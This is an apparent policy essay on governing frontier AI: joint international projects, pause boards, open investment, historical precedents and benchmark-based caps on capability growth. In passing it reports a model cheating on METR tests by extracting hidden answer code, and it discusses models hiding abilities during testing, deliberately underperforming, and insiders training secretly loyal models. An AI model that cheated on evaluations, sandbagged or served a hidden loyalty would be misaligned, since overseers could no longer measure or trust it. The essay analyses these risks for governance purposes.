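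A joint project adds the risk of spying by foreign staff. Belfield gives the example of Klaus Fuchs, a British citizen who was perhaps the most damaging Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project. Belfield proposes strict vetting and American control of the site, which would make the project safer from spies but give the other partners less influence over it.

### One decision to stop

Hastings-Woodhouse sees central control as a key advantage because the project could set one standard for when to pause, without the risk that a less careful competitor would benefit. To illustrate that risk, she cites the version of Anthropic's safety policy in force when she was writing, which let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. This is the most convincing part of the case for one project, at least when it comes to developers inside it.

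Stopping would still take political will. Forethought argues that governments that founded the project to beat China might find it harder to pause at the crucial moment, even with a longer lead. A single project would avoid the problem of careful companies being unable to restrain a careless one, but if its leader were careless, the whole field would follow. Forethought suggests an alternative in which several companies could continue, but each would need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model.

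### Concentrated power

A developer with no rivals has less reason to share its best systems. Companies today sell access because a competitor will take their customers if they don't. A single project could keep its strongest models for itself and the government, and everyone else would fall behind at whatever those models help with, from running a business to checking what officials say. Forethought also expects the project and the government to grow closer, since a president can spend more time on one project than on each of five.

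In the extreme case, a small group could use the models to seize power permanently. Someone inside the project might train a model to be secretly loyal to them, and fewer outside experts would be able to find out. The precedents for oversight are not encouraging. Belfield notes that the US government kept the Manhattan Project's funding secret from the Cabinet, the Vice President and Congress.

Governments could write rules against this. Forethought suggests letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, and barring the project from political lobbying or investing in the media. But it objects that such rules are only policy, and a powerful enough project could ignore them. Allied governments with votes, encrypted weights and shutdown switches, as in the Intelsat-style design, would be a better check than rules alone, but only if they were willing to use these powers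 against the United States.

Keeping several companies doesn't guarantee that power stays spread out either. Once AI can do AI research, the leading company might pull so far ahead that the others no longer matter. To prevent this, Forethought would consider making the leader sell its rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) of its best one. This would be a heavy intervention, and a government able to impose it could probably impose substantial safety regulation too.

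### Safeguards inside a central project

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safeguards for a government-run project, based partly on interviews with experts. The last column of the table lists dangers that would remain even if each safeguard worked as intended.

| Safeguard | Danger it addresses | Danger it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Regular and emergency reports, with protection for dissenters | Leaders hear of a problem too late | Leaders hear of it and carry on |
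| Pause rules and safety cases at fixed checkpoints | A dangerous training run continues | A model hides its abilities during tests |
| A board of civilian experts with legal power to refuse | Managers approve unsafe steps | The government misuses a model that works as intended |
| Separate teams for audit and for estimating risk | Safety methods fail unnoticed, or pressure distorts risk estimates | Nobody knows how to measure the risk |
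| A division for intelligence and crisis planning | Exaggerated fear of a rival; war, theft or a coup catches the project unprepared | The people in charge of the plans lead the coup |
| A separate programme to develop verification tools | The project has no workable treaty to turn to | Rivals refuse to sign one |
| Limits on automated AI research | Research outruns human supervision | Leaders raise the limits when a rival speeds up |

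The pause rules are the most detailed. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run through one designated colleague, whom the project would keep away from the model so that the model could not manipulate them. Extending the halt would require approval from increasingly senior people, and finally from the board, so a saboteur could interrupt work only briefly. A supermajority of the board would also have to approve each major step, such as training a new model or starting to use one internally.

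The board needs a convincing safety case to approve a step, but Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that nobody can yet write a full one for models much more advanced than today's. She concludes that a project following her rules would probably have to pause. She also estimates that if AI made research thirty times faster, people might have to spend thirty times as many hours reviewing the research to supervise it, or else slow it down.

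These safeguards protect much better against accidents than against the project's own leaders. The board would judge only technical safety, so it could not object to a reliable model that the government used to spy on its opponents. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves concentration of power outside her scope, apart from a plan for responding to an attempted coup, possibly with emergency shutdowns or the military. Her board also gets its authority from the US Congress. The members of a joint project would need another source, or they would depend on an American law that Congress could repeal.

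### Open global investment

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes a way to share control without a government project. One or more private companies would develop AGI and sell shares to people, funds and governments worldwide, including rivals of the host country. The host, probably the United States, would regulate the companies and could stop unsafe development. It would also promise not to nationalise them, impose punitive taxes or force foreign shareholders to sell. To make the promise more believable, a company could put some of its data centres abroad, or give a group of foreign governments keys that could shut down its computers if enough of them acted together.

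Bostrom takes no side on whether there should be one company or several. If there were only one, the government might suppress its competitors or let it buy them, so private ownership would not by itself avoid the dangers of centralisation. But he hopes that anything important would need the agreement of both the company and the government, whereas a state-run project would need only the government's.

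Bostrom prefers companies when timelines are short mainly because they already exist. Courts know how to enforce shareholders' rights, private investors can supply the money, and the present owners would resist this model less than nationalisation. A new treaty organisation could take years to set up and might then be too slow to compete. He describes his model as "basically the status quo", or rather an ideal that the status quo partly resembles, and he doesn't claim great confidence in it. Because the model is close to current arrangements, it needs fewer new institutions but would also change less.

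Bostrom also argues that it is fairer than a national project. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. He estimates it at roughly 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. A project owned equally by all Americans, and only by them, would score 0.96, because Americans are only 4.2% of the world's population. This advantage may disappear when the comparison is with a joint project. The nine founding countries of the Intelsat-style design have about 9% of the world's people, and if they shared the gains equally per head, the coefficient would be about 0.91.

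Small investors might also own shares but have little control. In Bostrom's example, the company issues shares with 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each, and important parties such as founders might receive the 1,000-vote shares. He gives these numbers only as an illustration. If founders held 1% of all shares, with 1,000 votes each, and everyone else's shares had one vote each, the founders would cast 91% of the votes.

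*Open Global Investment comparisons and critique*, an overview from October 2025, collects the main objections. One is that the United States may be unable to credibly promise to leave such a valuable company alone. Bostrom replies that demand for American bonds shows that investors still trust the country to honour its commitments. But bond demand is weak evidence that it would do so for a company on which national security might depend, and Bostrom writes in his own paper that AGI firms may be more vulnerable to seizure than defence contractors.

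Foreign shareholders might also get dividends but no access to the technology. Bostrom accepts that the host government might restrict sales of the best systems, and that China would probably continue its own programme even if it owned shares. He claims only that a stake might make China's efforts less urgent. He also concedes that other countries might prefer an Intelsat arrangement, because taxes on a company's profits go mainly to its home country.

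In the online discussion of *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the computer engineer Wei Dai objected that the plan would reward founders and early investors for increasing the danger to everyone. He had turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic at a $1 billion valuation, and by the time of the discussion the company was planning to raise money at $170 billion. Bostrom answered that governments should hesitate to confiscate gains made under the existing rules, though they could tax very large fortunes more heavily.

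Open investment could also make a pause harder. Bostrom wants politicians and wealthy people to own shares so that they will defend the company against seizure. These shareholders would also lose money if a regulator halted the company's work for a year, and they would have the influence to prevent the halt. According to the overview, Bostrom thinks that his model can expand to deal with most risks, but that a pause would fit better with a different proposal.

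### When each argument holds

One joint project is safer than several competing ones if regulators cannot restrain or secure several companies, if outsiders are too far behind to respond by speeding up, and if the partners have vetoes that still work once the project is powerful. Several projects are safer if governments can enforce common limits on all of them and protect each one from theft. Without enforceable limits, competition provides much less safety than its supporters hope, because companies could expose each other's faults and still rush to train the next model.

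People who agree on all of this may still disagree about a merger because they estimate the risk from misaligned AI differently. Forethought puts the chance of a misalignment catastrophe below 10%, and says that many others put it higher. Suppose that a merger would cut this risk by a quarter but add four percentage points to the risk of permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. Someone who puts the misalignment risk at 8% should then oppose the merger, because it removes two points of risk and adds four, while someone who puts it at 40% should clearly favor it, because it removes ten.

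Bostrom's argument depends more on how soon AGI arrives. If AGI is two or three years away, governments may have little choice but to work with existing companies. If it is fifteen years away, they could negotiate a joint project and test its voting rules before much depended on them, and the speed of working through company law would matter less.

Forethought thinks the quality of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. For example, a central project might do only the basic training and safety testing, and share models nearly as capable as its best with companies that adapt and sell them. This would keep one place to stop dangerous training while leaving other organisations with real capabilities of their own. But either arrangement needs a competent American government to work well, and a government that could not regulate five companies would probably run a single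 project badly too.

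## What makes a joint project hard to set up?

### Agreeing on members

Founders have to agree on which countries will be members before they can write voting rules or a budget, and this is awkward even among friendly neighbours. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a set of very large AI data centres, and its president said she wanted to replicate the success of CERN. Yet Switzerland, CERN's main host, might not be able to take part, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe's 'CERN for AI'*. A Commission spokeswoman said that the initiative was normally for EU countries and that the reference to CERN was symbolic. Excluding Switzerland would leave out two strong technical universities and the owner of one of the world's fastest supercomputers.

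Rival powers are much harder to bring together, because each wants to see the other's concessions before making its own. Governments had this argument about nuclear weapons in 1946. That June, the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, starting with the uranium mines, and inspect the rest. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the controls were working.

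Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy all stocks within three months, and work out controls afterwards. The Americans would not give up their bombs for a promise they couldn't check, and the Soviets would not open their territory and give up their veto while only the Americans had bombs. At the end of December the commission backed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Without Soviet agreement the plan went no further, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. A different order might not have saved the plan, since Stalin had set up a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb.

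An AI project that included both the United States and China would face the same dispute. The United States might want inspectors in Chinese data centres before American companies handed their models to a joint laboratory, while China might want the Americans to stop training first. The atomic version was easier in some ways. The American government owned its bombs and the factories that made them, so it could give them up without buying anyone out. Inspectors could watch technicians take a bomb apart and know there was one fewer. But if a country deleted a model in front of inspectors, it could still have a copy elsewhere. AI companies also earn money from their models, so the side that stopped first would lose revenue as well as security.

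### Paying or compelling the owners

Buying OpenAI and Anthropic for a joint project would cost $3 trillion at their November 2026 valuations, more than two-fifths of what the US federal government spent in the 2025 fiscal year. The buyers would still not have Google DeepMind, which belongs to Alphabet, or xAI, which has merged with the rocket company SpaceX. In September, OpenAI was trying to raise money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. The first part of the deal closed in early November at $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Anthropic went public two weeks later, and its closing price that day valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to CNA's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*.

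The exact price would depend on the date of purchase and on who counts as an owner. Anthropic's value rose by about $250 billion on its first day of trading. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion* explains that the valuation at the offering price includes securities such as stock options and restricted stock, and that the company was worth about $1.1 trillion without them. A government that didn't pay for those securities would save about $400 billion, but it would probably lose many of the staff it wanted to acquire.

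Founders could offer shares in the project instead of cash. In Forethought's Intelsat-style design, later buyers can hold 23% of the equity, so the whole project would have to be worth about $13 trillion for that stake to be worth $3 trillion. Forethought avoids the problem by hiring a company as a contractor and leaving its shareholders in place, though the training limit would still reduce the value of the companies that did not get the contract.

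The US government could also try compulsion. The table shows its main options.

| Power | What the government could do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Make a company fill government orders before all others | The government has to pay, and the company keeps its models |
| Compulsory purchase | Take over data centres, models or whole companies | Congress must authorise it, and owners can demand market value |
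| Export controls | Stop a company from supplying foreign users | The company doesn't have to hand anything over |
| A licence for large training runs | Reserve frontier training for the joint project | This needs a new law, and companies could sue for compensation |

Belfield thinks the government would rely mainly on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets it require companies to fill its orders before others. It could use these orders to get a model trained or tested, but not to merge two companies. A president who went further without Congress would probably lose in court. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. Taking a company's methods without buying the company could be expensive, because the Court held in 1984, in a case brought by the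 chemical company Monsanto, that trade secrets can be property for which the government must pay.

Export controls are quicker. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) describes how the US government used them in June 2026 to force the shutdown of Fable 5, an Anthropic model that Leicht calls the leading one at the time. Leicht thinks officials chose export controls because they were the most powerful tool available at short notice. But forcing a shutdown does not give a government the model or the help of the people who built it.

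A licensing law looks like the cheapest way to compel companies, because American courts usually order compensation for a regulation only if it destroys most of a property's value. A company barred from training larger models could still sell its existing ones. The project would then have to recruit from companies it had just forced out of frontier development. Its foreign members would also depend on American law throughout, because neither Britain nor Japan can compel a company in San Francisco.

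Even before the courts intervened, politics might stop the government from forcing companies to join. Belfield notes that executives hold much of their wealth in their companies' shares, and that technology companies made up around a third of the value of the S&P 500 in 2024. No American government would want to crash the stock market by preventing the companies from profiting from frontier AI, so he expects a partnership in which they keep making money. This makes them more willing to join but also preserves their incentive to move fast.

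### Pooling models and trade secrets

Once the owners agree in principle, somebody has to decide what each company's contribution is worth. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a buyer can't judge the value of a secret without seeing it, and after seeing it no longer needs to pay. Suppose one company has a training method that halves the cost of a model. Its partners can't check the saving unless the company describes the method, but if it does so before they agree on shares, they can use the method even if the talks fail. A neutral panel could inspect every company's methods and set the shares, but its members would then know more about frontier AI than anyone in the industry, so they would need as much protection as the models.

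Partners also have to worry about what happens after they have shared everything, as Britain learned from the atomic bomb. In 1941 British scientists were ahead of the Americans in working out how to build one, and in October President Roosevelt suggested to Winston Churchill that the two countries coordinate or even combine their work. Britain responded coolly. By the summer of 1942 the Americans had overtaken it, and when Britain asked for a merger, American officials limited what they would share.

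The two leaders settled the dispute in the Quebec Agreement of August 1943. Britain sent many of its best scientists to the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, and each country promised not to use the bomb without the other's consent. Three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian sat on the supervising committee. Britain let the American president decide what commercial benefits it would get after the war.

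Belfield writes that Britain and Canada had no part in decision-making, which is slightly too strong. Britain formally consented to the use of the bomb against Japan in July 1945, although it had little chance of refusing. He is right about what came next. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in September 1944 that full collaboration would continue after the war, but in August 1946 President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which stopped the United States from sharing atomic secrets with any foreign country. Congress wrote the law largely unaware of the wartime promises. Britain built its own bomb, tested it in October 1952, and regained close cooperation only in 1958.

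Britain handed over nearly everything it could offer at the start, which was a mistake if it had a choice. Some partners in an AI project would be better placed. The Netherlands, for example, supplies and maintains chip-making machines, and could still withhold machines or maintenance in the project's fifth year. A country that mainly contributed researchers, as Britain might again, would have more reason to insist that the US Congress approve its rights instead of relying on a president's promise.

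Even then, a partner could lose access by accident. Leicht says that allied countries lost access to Fable 5 as "mere collateral damage" of a decision about American cybersecurity, and that officials hadn't seriously considered the effect on them. He argues in the same essay that countries should build their own frontier AI, so he has a reason to stress the episode, but an American-led joint project would have to address this risk.

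Belfield suggests two ways for such a project to share a finished model. Users in member countries could connect to it at a central site, which keeps the weights safer but lets the host cut them off. Or the project could send the weights to licensed organisations in each country, which would run the model and adapt it to local needs. He compares the second option to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships it to power stations, with inspectors checking that nobody diverts it. But power stations have to reorder fuel, whereas a country that secretly copied the weights would never need another delivery. After 1946 Britain took years to turn its scientists' knowledge into factories. An AI partner with a copy of the weights and enough computers could carry on the same day if it were cut off. A local copy would therefore protect a junior partner well, but the senior partner is likely to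 refuse it for the same reason.

### Clearing staff

Strict vetting would require a government order. Belfield points out that American companies are not allowed to reject job applicants for being non-citizens unless the government requires it, and that no company will accept the cost and delay of the highest security levels unless its competitors have to do the same. Governments would then have to decide whether to trust each other's checks. The Manhattan Project accepted British assurances about the British scientists it took in, including Klaus Fuchs, who was a Soviet spy. If each member instead vetted all staff itself, a researcher on a nine-country project might have to pass nine investigations, and any member could keep out another's nationals.

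Hausenloy and colleagues are more optimistic about secrecy. They note that the US military kept the nature of the Manhattan Project secret from 1942 to 1946, even though 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. This is weak evidence that an AI project could be kept secret, because the Manhattan Project was hidden from the public but not from the Soviet Union, the rival that mattered most. Most of its workers also knew only their own small part of the job. An AI researcher may need to see the training code and the model to be useful, and could carry out the most valuable part on a small drive.

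The proposal relies on non-compete clauses, which California, where several of the leading companies have their headquarters, generally refuses to enforce against employees. Unless federal law overrode state law, researchers could leave the joint project for a Californian company and take their experience with them.

### Choosing the host

The twelve European countries that founded CERN chose a site fairly easily. Their provisional council picked Geneva in October 1952, partly because Switzerland was neutral, and the canton's voters approved the laboratory by about two to one the following year.

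ITER, the fusion reactor project, had a much harder time choosing a site. Its members split between a French site and a Japanese one and took about eighteen months to settle on France, in June 2005. In return for giving way, Japan received about twice as many staff posts and contracts as its contribution would have earned, along with European money for research in Japan and support for a Japanese director-general.

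Compensation like this might work less well for AI. France wouldn't gain a weapon or a profitable power station by seizing ITER, but a country hosting an AI project could seize a system that was ready to use. Neutral hosts would be less threatening, but they may lack enough electricity. Belfield estimates that a frontier data centre in 2030 could need 5 gigawatts. That is well over half of peak electricity demand in Singapore, the host that Hausenloy and colleagues suggest.

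The project could spread its computers over several countries so that no host had all of them. Belfield thinks this would cost more, run less efficiently, and make the system harder to protect and monitor. The project would also have a harder time showing outsiders that nobody was training a secret model. Founders who fear seizure by the host more than theft by an outsider might still accept these drawbacks, as Forethought does in proposing to place half the computers outside the United States.

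### Acting before the technology moves on

Founding takes time, and the projects that gave their members the most equal terms took the longest.

| Project | Members | First proposal | Agreement | First major result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic merger | United States and Britain, with Canada on the committee | October 1941 | August 1943 | Bomb test, July 1945 |
| CERN | 12 European states | December 1949 | Signed July 1953, in force September 1954 | First accelerator, 1957 |
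| ITER | EU, United States, Russia, Japan, China, South Korea and India | November 1985 | Signed November 2006, in force October 2007 | Research operations planned for 2034 |

The atomic merger was quick because the Americans were at war and already had a project, which Britain only had to join. CERN gave each country one vote and took nearly five years to go from a proposal to a treaty in force. ITER took almost 22 years, during which the United States left and came back. A joint AI project could follow the atomic example and bring allies into an existing American effort, but the allies would then be in Britain's position, joining a project the Americans had already set up. Intelsat's founders compromised by agreeing to interim terms that they promised to renegotiate.

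Even CERN's pace would be slow for AI. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, four years after GPT-2, and by Belfield's figures the newer model took 10,000 times as much compute to train. If negotiators began with a limit based on the best model of the day, their treaty might cover dozens of ordinary products by the time they signed it. Belfield also expects other buyers to have ordered the current generation of chips before governments agree on a budget, so his pilot would have to wait for the next generation to produce its first model.

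How members share costs also affects a project's speed. CERN's members pay cash in proportion to national income, and the laboratory buys what it needs. In ITER, the EU covers about 45% of the construction cost and the other six members about 9% each, but they contribute mostly components made by their own industries. This keeps the work and expertise at home, but parts made on different continents must fit together, and one late or faulty part can delay the whole machine. An AI project would do better with CERN's method, because it could buy the best chips from whoever made them. Governments may resist, since most of that money would go to a few companies in the United States and East Asia.

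CERN and ITER also had far less private business to displace. No company was selling the results of particle physics in 1954, and fusion power still had no customers in 2006, so governments could fund either laboratory without closing a profitable industry or arguing over who would own the revenue. There was also no real risk that a member would quickly copy the accelerator or the reactor and continue alone. These differences make an AI project harder to found than the dates in the table suggest, unless a crisis makes governments act with the urgency they had in 1943.

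### What governments had done by the end of 2026

The closest thing to a step towards a joint project has come from Europe. On 2 December 2026, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Finland, Luxembourg and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the support of the European Commission. According to the most detailed account, Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, the countries would form a consortium to pool public computing capacity. The consortium would own a non-profit laboratory that hires researchers and chooses its own projects. Other countries could join later.

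The plan already shows some of the problems above. By early December the countries had not set up the consortium or the laboratory, which should begin work in the second quarter of 2027, and had not said which national computers the laboratory would use. The founders want both open science and companies created from the results, and they have not decided how freely others may reuse the laboratory's models. The initiative also seems to be behind schedule. EFAI is probably the successor to a similar non-profit effort by France, Germany and the Commission, which Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative* describes as due to start in the first quarter of 2026. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* lists some of the same research priorities for that earlier effort.

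EFAI is also small by frontier standards. French officials value the resources for its first phase at more than €1 billion, of which private partners, including the chip company AMD, have promised €800 million over five years. Part of this will come as computing time and engineering help instead of money. Prothom Alo reports that Anthropic alone spent about $14 billion on computing in the first nine months of 2026. The seven governments are considering an additional 100 million hours a year on graphics processors, the chips used for most AI training. That equals about 11,400 chips running continuously, while Belfield's 2030 data centre would have tens of millions.

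EFAI's founders may not want to train the largest language models. Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* reports that the laboratory will look beyond them to models of the physical world, new training methods and AI for scientific discovery. If one of these approaches worked, a small laboratory might reach the frontier cheaply. Otherwise, EFAI is the kind of shared research laboratory that doesn't change the race between the leading companies.

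Europe's "AI gigafactories" are shared computers that are easy to confuse with a joint project, partly because the Commission called them "akin to a CERN for AI" in *EU launches InvestAI initiative* (2025). The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* describes a plan for up to seven sites, with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion from investors. Eighteen countries will help buy computing time, which companies, universities and public bodies will use to train or run their own models. No common body will decide which frontier model to build or when to stop. The Decoder's *EU pools up to €30 billion for AI gigafactories* compares the total with the more than $600 billion that large American technology companies plan to spend on data centres in 2026.

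Other agreements require less of governments. In February 2026 Canada and Germany signed a declaration of intent to expand AI research and address skills shortages, as CityNews' *Canada and Germany sign declaration of intent to grow AI field together* (2026) reports. In April the British technology secretary said Britain would work with France, Germany, Canada and other "middle powers" on AI security, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Neither report mentions a shared frontier model. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* urged the EU to go further and share the costs of frontier development with countries such as Britain, Japan and India, since catching up alone is probably too expensive for any of them.

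European leaders presented their plans in December as a way to catch up. At the Paris summit where they launched EFAI, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said Europe had no choice but to accelerate and wanted to win the race, according to Boursorama's *Huit géants industriels européens s'engagent sur des projets* (2026). The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technology over the past year. Fear of being cut off may persuade governments to pay for a joint project, but governments that founded one for that reason would have little interest in slowing down while they were still behind.

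## What would a yearly limit on capability growth measure?

OpenAI outlined a limit on capability growth in 2023 but gave no way to tell whether a company had broken it. Governments would first have to agree on a unit of capability, a starting point, a period over which to measure growth, and a rule for models that companies use only internally. The limit would then be a maximum score that starts at an agreed level and rises by an agreed amount each year. No company could develop a model that scored above it.

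Without an agreed unit, each party could pick the measure on which its models had improved least. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, at first gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 61 points on its Intelligence Index, the same as the model it replaced, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The company then rebuilt the index with harder tasks and more private tests, and Astra scored six points higher than its predecessor on the new version (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Under the old index, OpenAI would have used none of its yearly allowance. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* later gave the same model 57, so a treaty would have to specify a version of the index as well as a number of points.

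The starting point matters because some developers are ahead of others. On the index described below, the best Chinese model by August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3, scored 157.3, and the best American model scored 162.5. If every developer could add seven points a year to its own level, the American lead would be permanent. If all developers shared a ceiling of 169.5, Moonshot could add twelve points before it had to slow down. Either way, companies would have a reason to finish their strongest models just before the start date, to raise the starting level.

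If the limit applied to calendar years, a company could add seven points on 31 December and seven more the next day. Comparing each model with the frontier twelve months earlier would prevent this. Governments would also have to decide whether unused points carry over, since points saved over several years could allow one very large jump.

Finally, a cap on released models alone would let a company build a much stronger model and use it privately for AI research. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* therefore proposes that auditors see test results for internal models. Companies already allow some of this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol about two weeks before the model's release. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the legal right to block any conclusions about risk that relied on non-public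 information (METR, 2026). Enforcing a treaty would require inspectors who could report a violation without the company's permission.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The best-developed candidate for a unit is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines models' results on 41 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. Epoch AI notes that the best models tend to get close to full marks on a benchmark within one to three years, so a single benchmark would not stay useful for long enough to serve a treaty.

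The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises with capability around that point. For example, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model at 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. At 150, it should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

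A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding values that fit the real scores, so nobody decides by hand which benchmarks are hard. This works because the results overlap. If models A and B have scores on one benchmark, and B and C have scores on another, B's scores help to place A and C on the same scale.

Epoch AI's scale has no natural zero and no maximum. Epoch sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and every other score is relative to those two. A cap therefore has to be a number of points, because a percentage would depend on which two reference scores Epoch chose. For a model that scores 162.5, five per cent is about eight points. If Epoch had set both reference scores 100 points lower, five per cent of the same model's score would be about three points.

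### A cap of seven points a year

In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Since then, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, which used data up to 1 September 2026. A cap at half this rate would allow seven points a year.

Governments might prefer to return to the pace before reasoning models, but estimates of that pace differ. The same analysis gives 6 points a year for non-reasoning models, while an earlier one by Epoch AI gives about 8 for the period before April 2024.

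Suppose a seven-point yearly cap had started on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5. The ceiling for the next twelve months would have been 169.5. In September, Epoch AI listed GPT-6 Astra at 167. Astra would have used 4.5 points, or 64% of the year's allowance, in less than three months, and no developer could have gone more than 2.5 points higher until the following June. If the ceiling had instead risen a little each day, it would have been about 164 when Astra came out, and OpenAI would have exceeded it by about three points.

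Up to one point of this rise, from 162.5 to 167, may come from re-estimation rather than real improvement. The index re-estimates every model's score whenever new results arrive, even if that model's own results have not changed, and these two scores come from separate estimates. The real rise could therefore be as small as 3.5 points, half the allowance.

Over longer periods the shift can be larger. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology site, reported in April 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had scored 159, but its score in the September data was 161.7. If the April report was accurate, re-estimation moved the score by more than a third of a year's allowance. Governments could reduce the problem by taking the new model's score and the starting level from the same estimate, so that a shift affecting both would cancel out.

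They would also have to decide who has the burden of proof when a score is uncertain. The 90% range for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, almost as wide as the whole 7-point allowance. If a new model's score is uncertain by about 3.2 points either way, a developer who must show with 95% confidence that the model is below the ceiling can use only 3.8 points of the allowance. If a regulator must instead show with the same confidence that the model is above the ceiling, the developer can go up by 10.2 points. Some of the error is probably common to both models in a comparison, so the true figures would be less extreme, but the burden of proof could still matter as much as the size of the cap.

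### Time horizons

METR's time horizon would be easier to explain to a legislature than an abstract score. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes how METR gives a model more than a hundred coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR then estimates the length of task that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this length is the time a person would need, not how long the model runs. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, even if it finishes them in ten minutes.

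A law could, for instance, limit the longest horizon to one doubling a year. When the Epoch index began, a doubling corresponded to roughly five index points. If that still held, a yearly cap of seven points would let horizons grow about 2.6-fold a year, compared with sevenfold at the present rate.

The results for GPT-5.6 Sol show why such a law would not work yet. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR reported three estimates, one for each way of counting such attempts.

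| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

If the legal limit were 20 hours, the model would be under it by the first method and over it by the other two. The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers as robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

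METR usually counts cheating as failure. This makes sense for research, but under a cap it would give developers a reason to leave a model's tendency to cheat uncorrected, because doing so can lower the model's measured time horizon.

Better-protected tests would help with cheating, but the estimates were imprecise even before cheating became a problem. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. The top of that range is more than two doublings above the bottom. METR would also need longer tasks to measure stronger models, and these are expensive to make, because checking that a task takes 200 hours means paying a skilled person for about five weeks.

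### The same model with different software

A model's score also depends on its harness, the software that gives it tools and controls what information the model keeps between steps. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple video games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that used features OpenAI had designed for its own models. The standard harness carried forward only the notes the model chose to write, while the other preserved the model's hidden reasoning and compressed long conversations.

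OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company had already seen this effect with Astra's predecessor. News reports then compared the predecessor's 7.8% on the standard harness with Astra's 99.9% on the other one, as The Next Web admits it did. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase.

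ARC Prize now publishes and labels both results for each model. This makes comparisons fairer, and governments could do this too by specifying the harness in the agreement. But the danger from a model depends on the best harness anyone can build for it. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level with a harness built by the chip company Nvidia. A model might therefore comply with the ceiling at release and exceed it months later without retraining. Inspectors could retest old models with the best harness they know of, or leave a margin for improvements, but they would have to guess how large that margin should be.

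### Deliberate underperformance

Developers normally want high scores, and they can inflate them by training on similar questions or rerunning a test under different conditions until the result improves. Under a growth cap, a company near the limit would want a low score, and it could easily get one by submitting results from a lower effort setting. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% at maximum reasoning effort but 17.5% at low effort.

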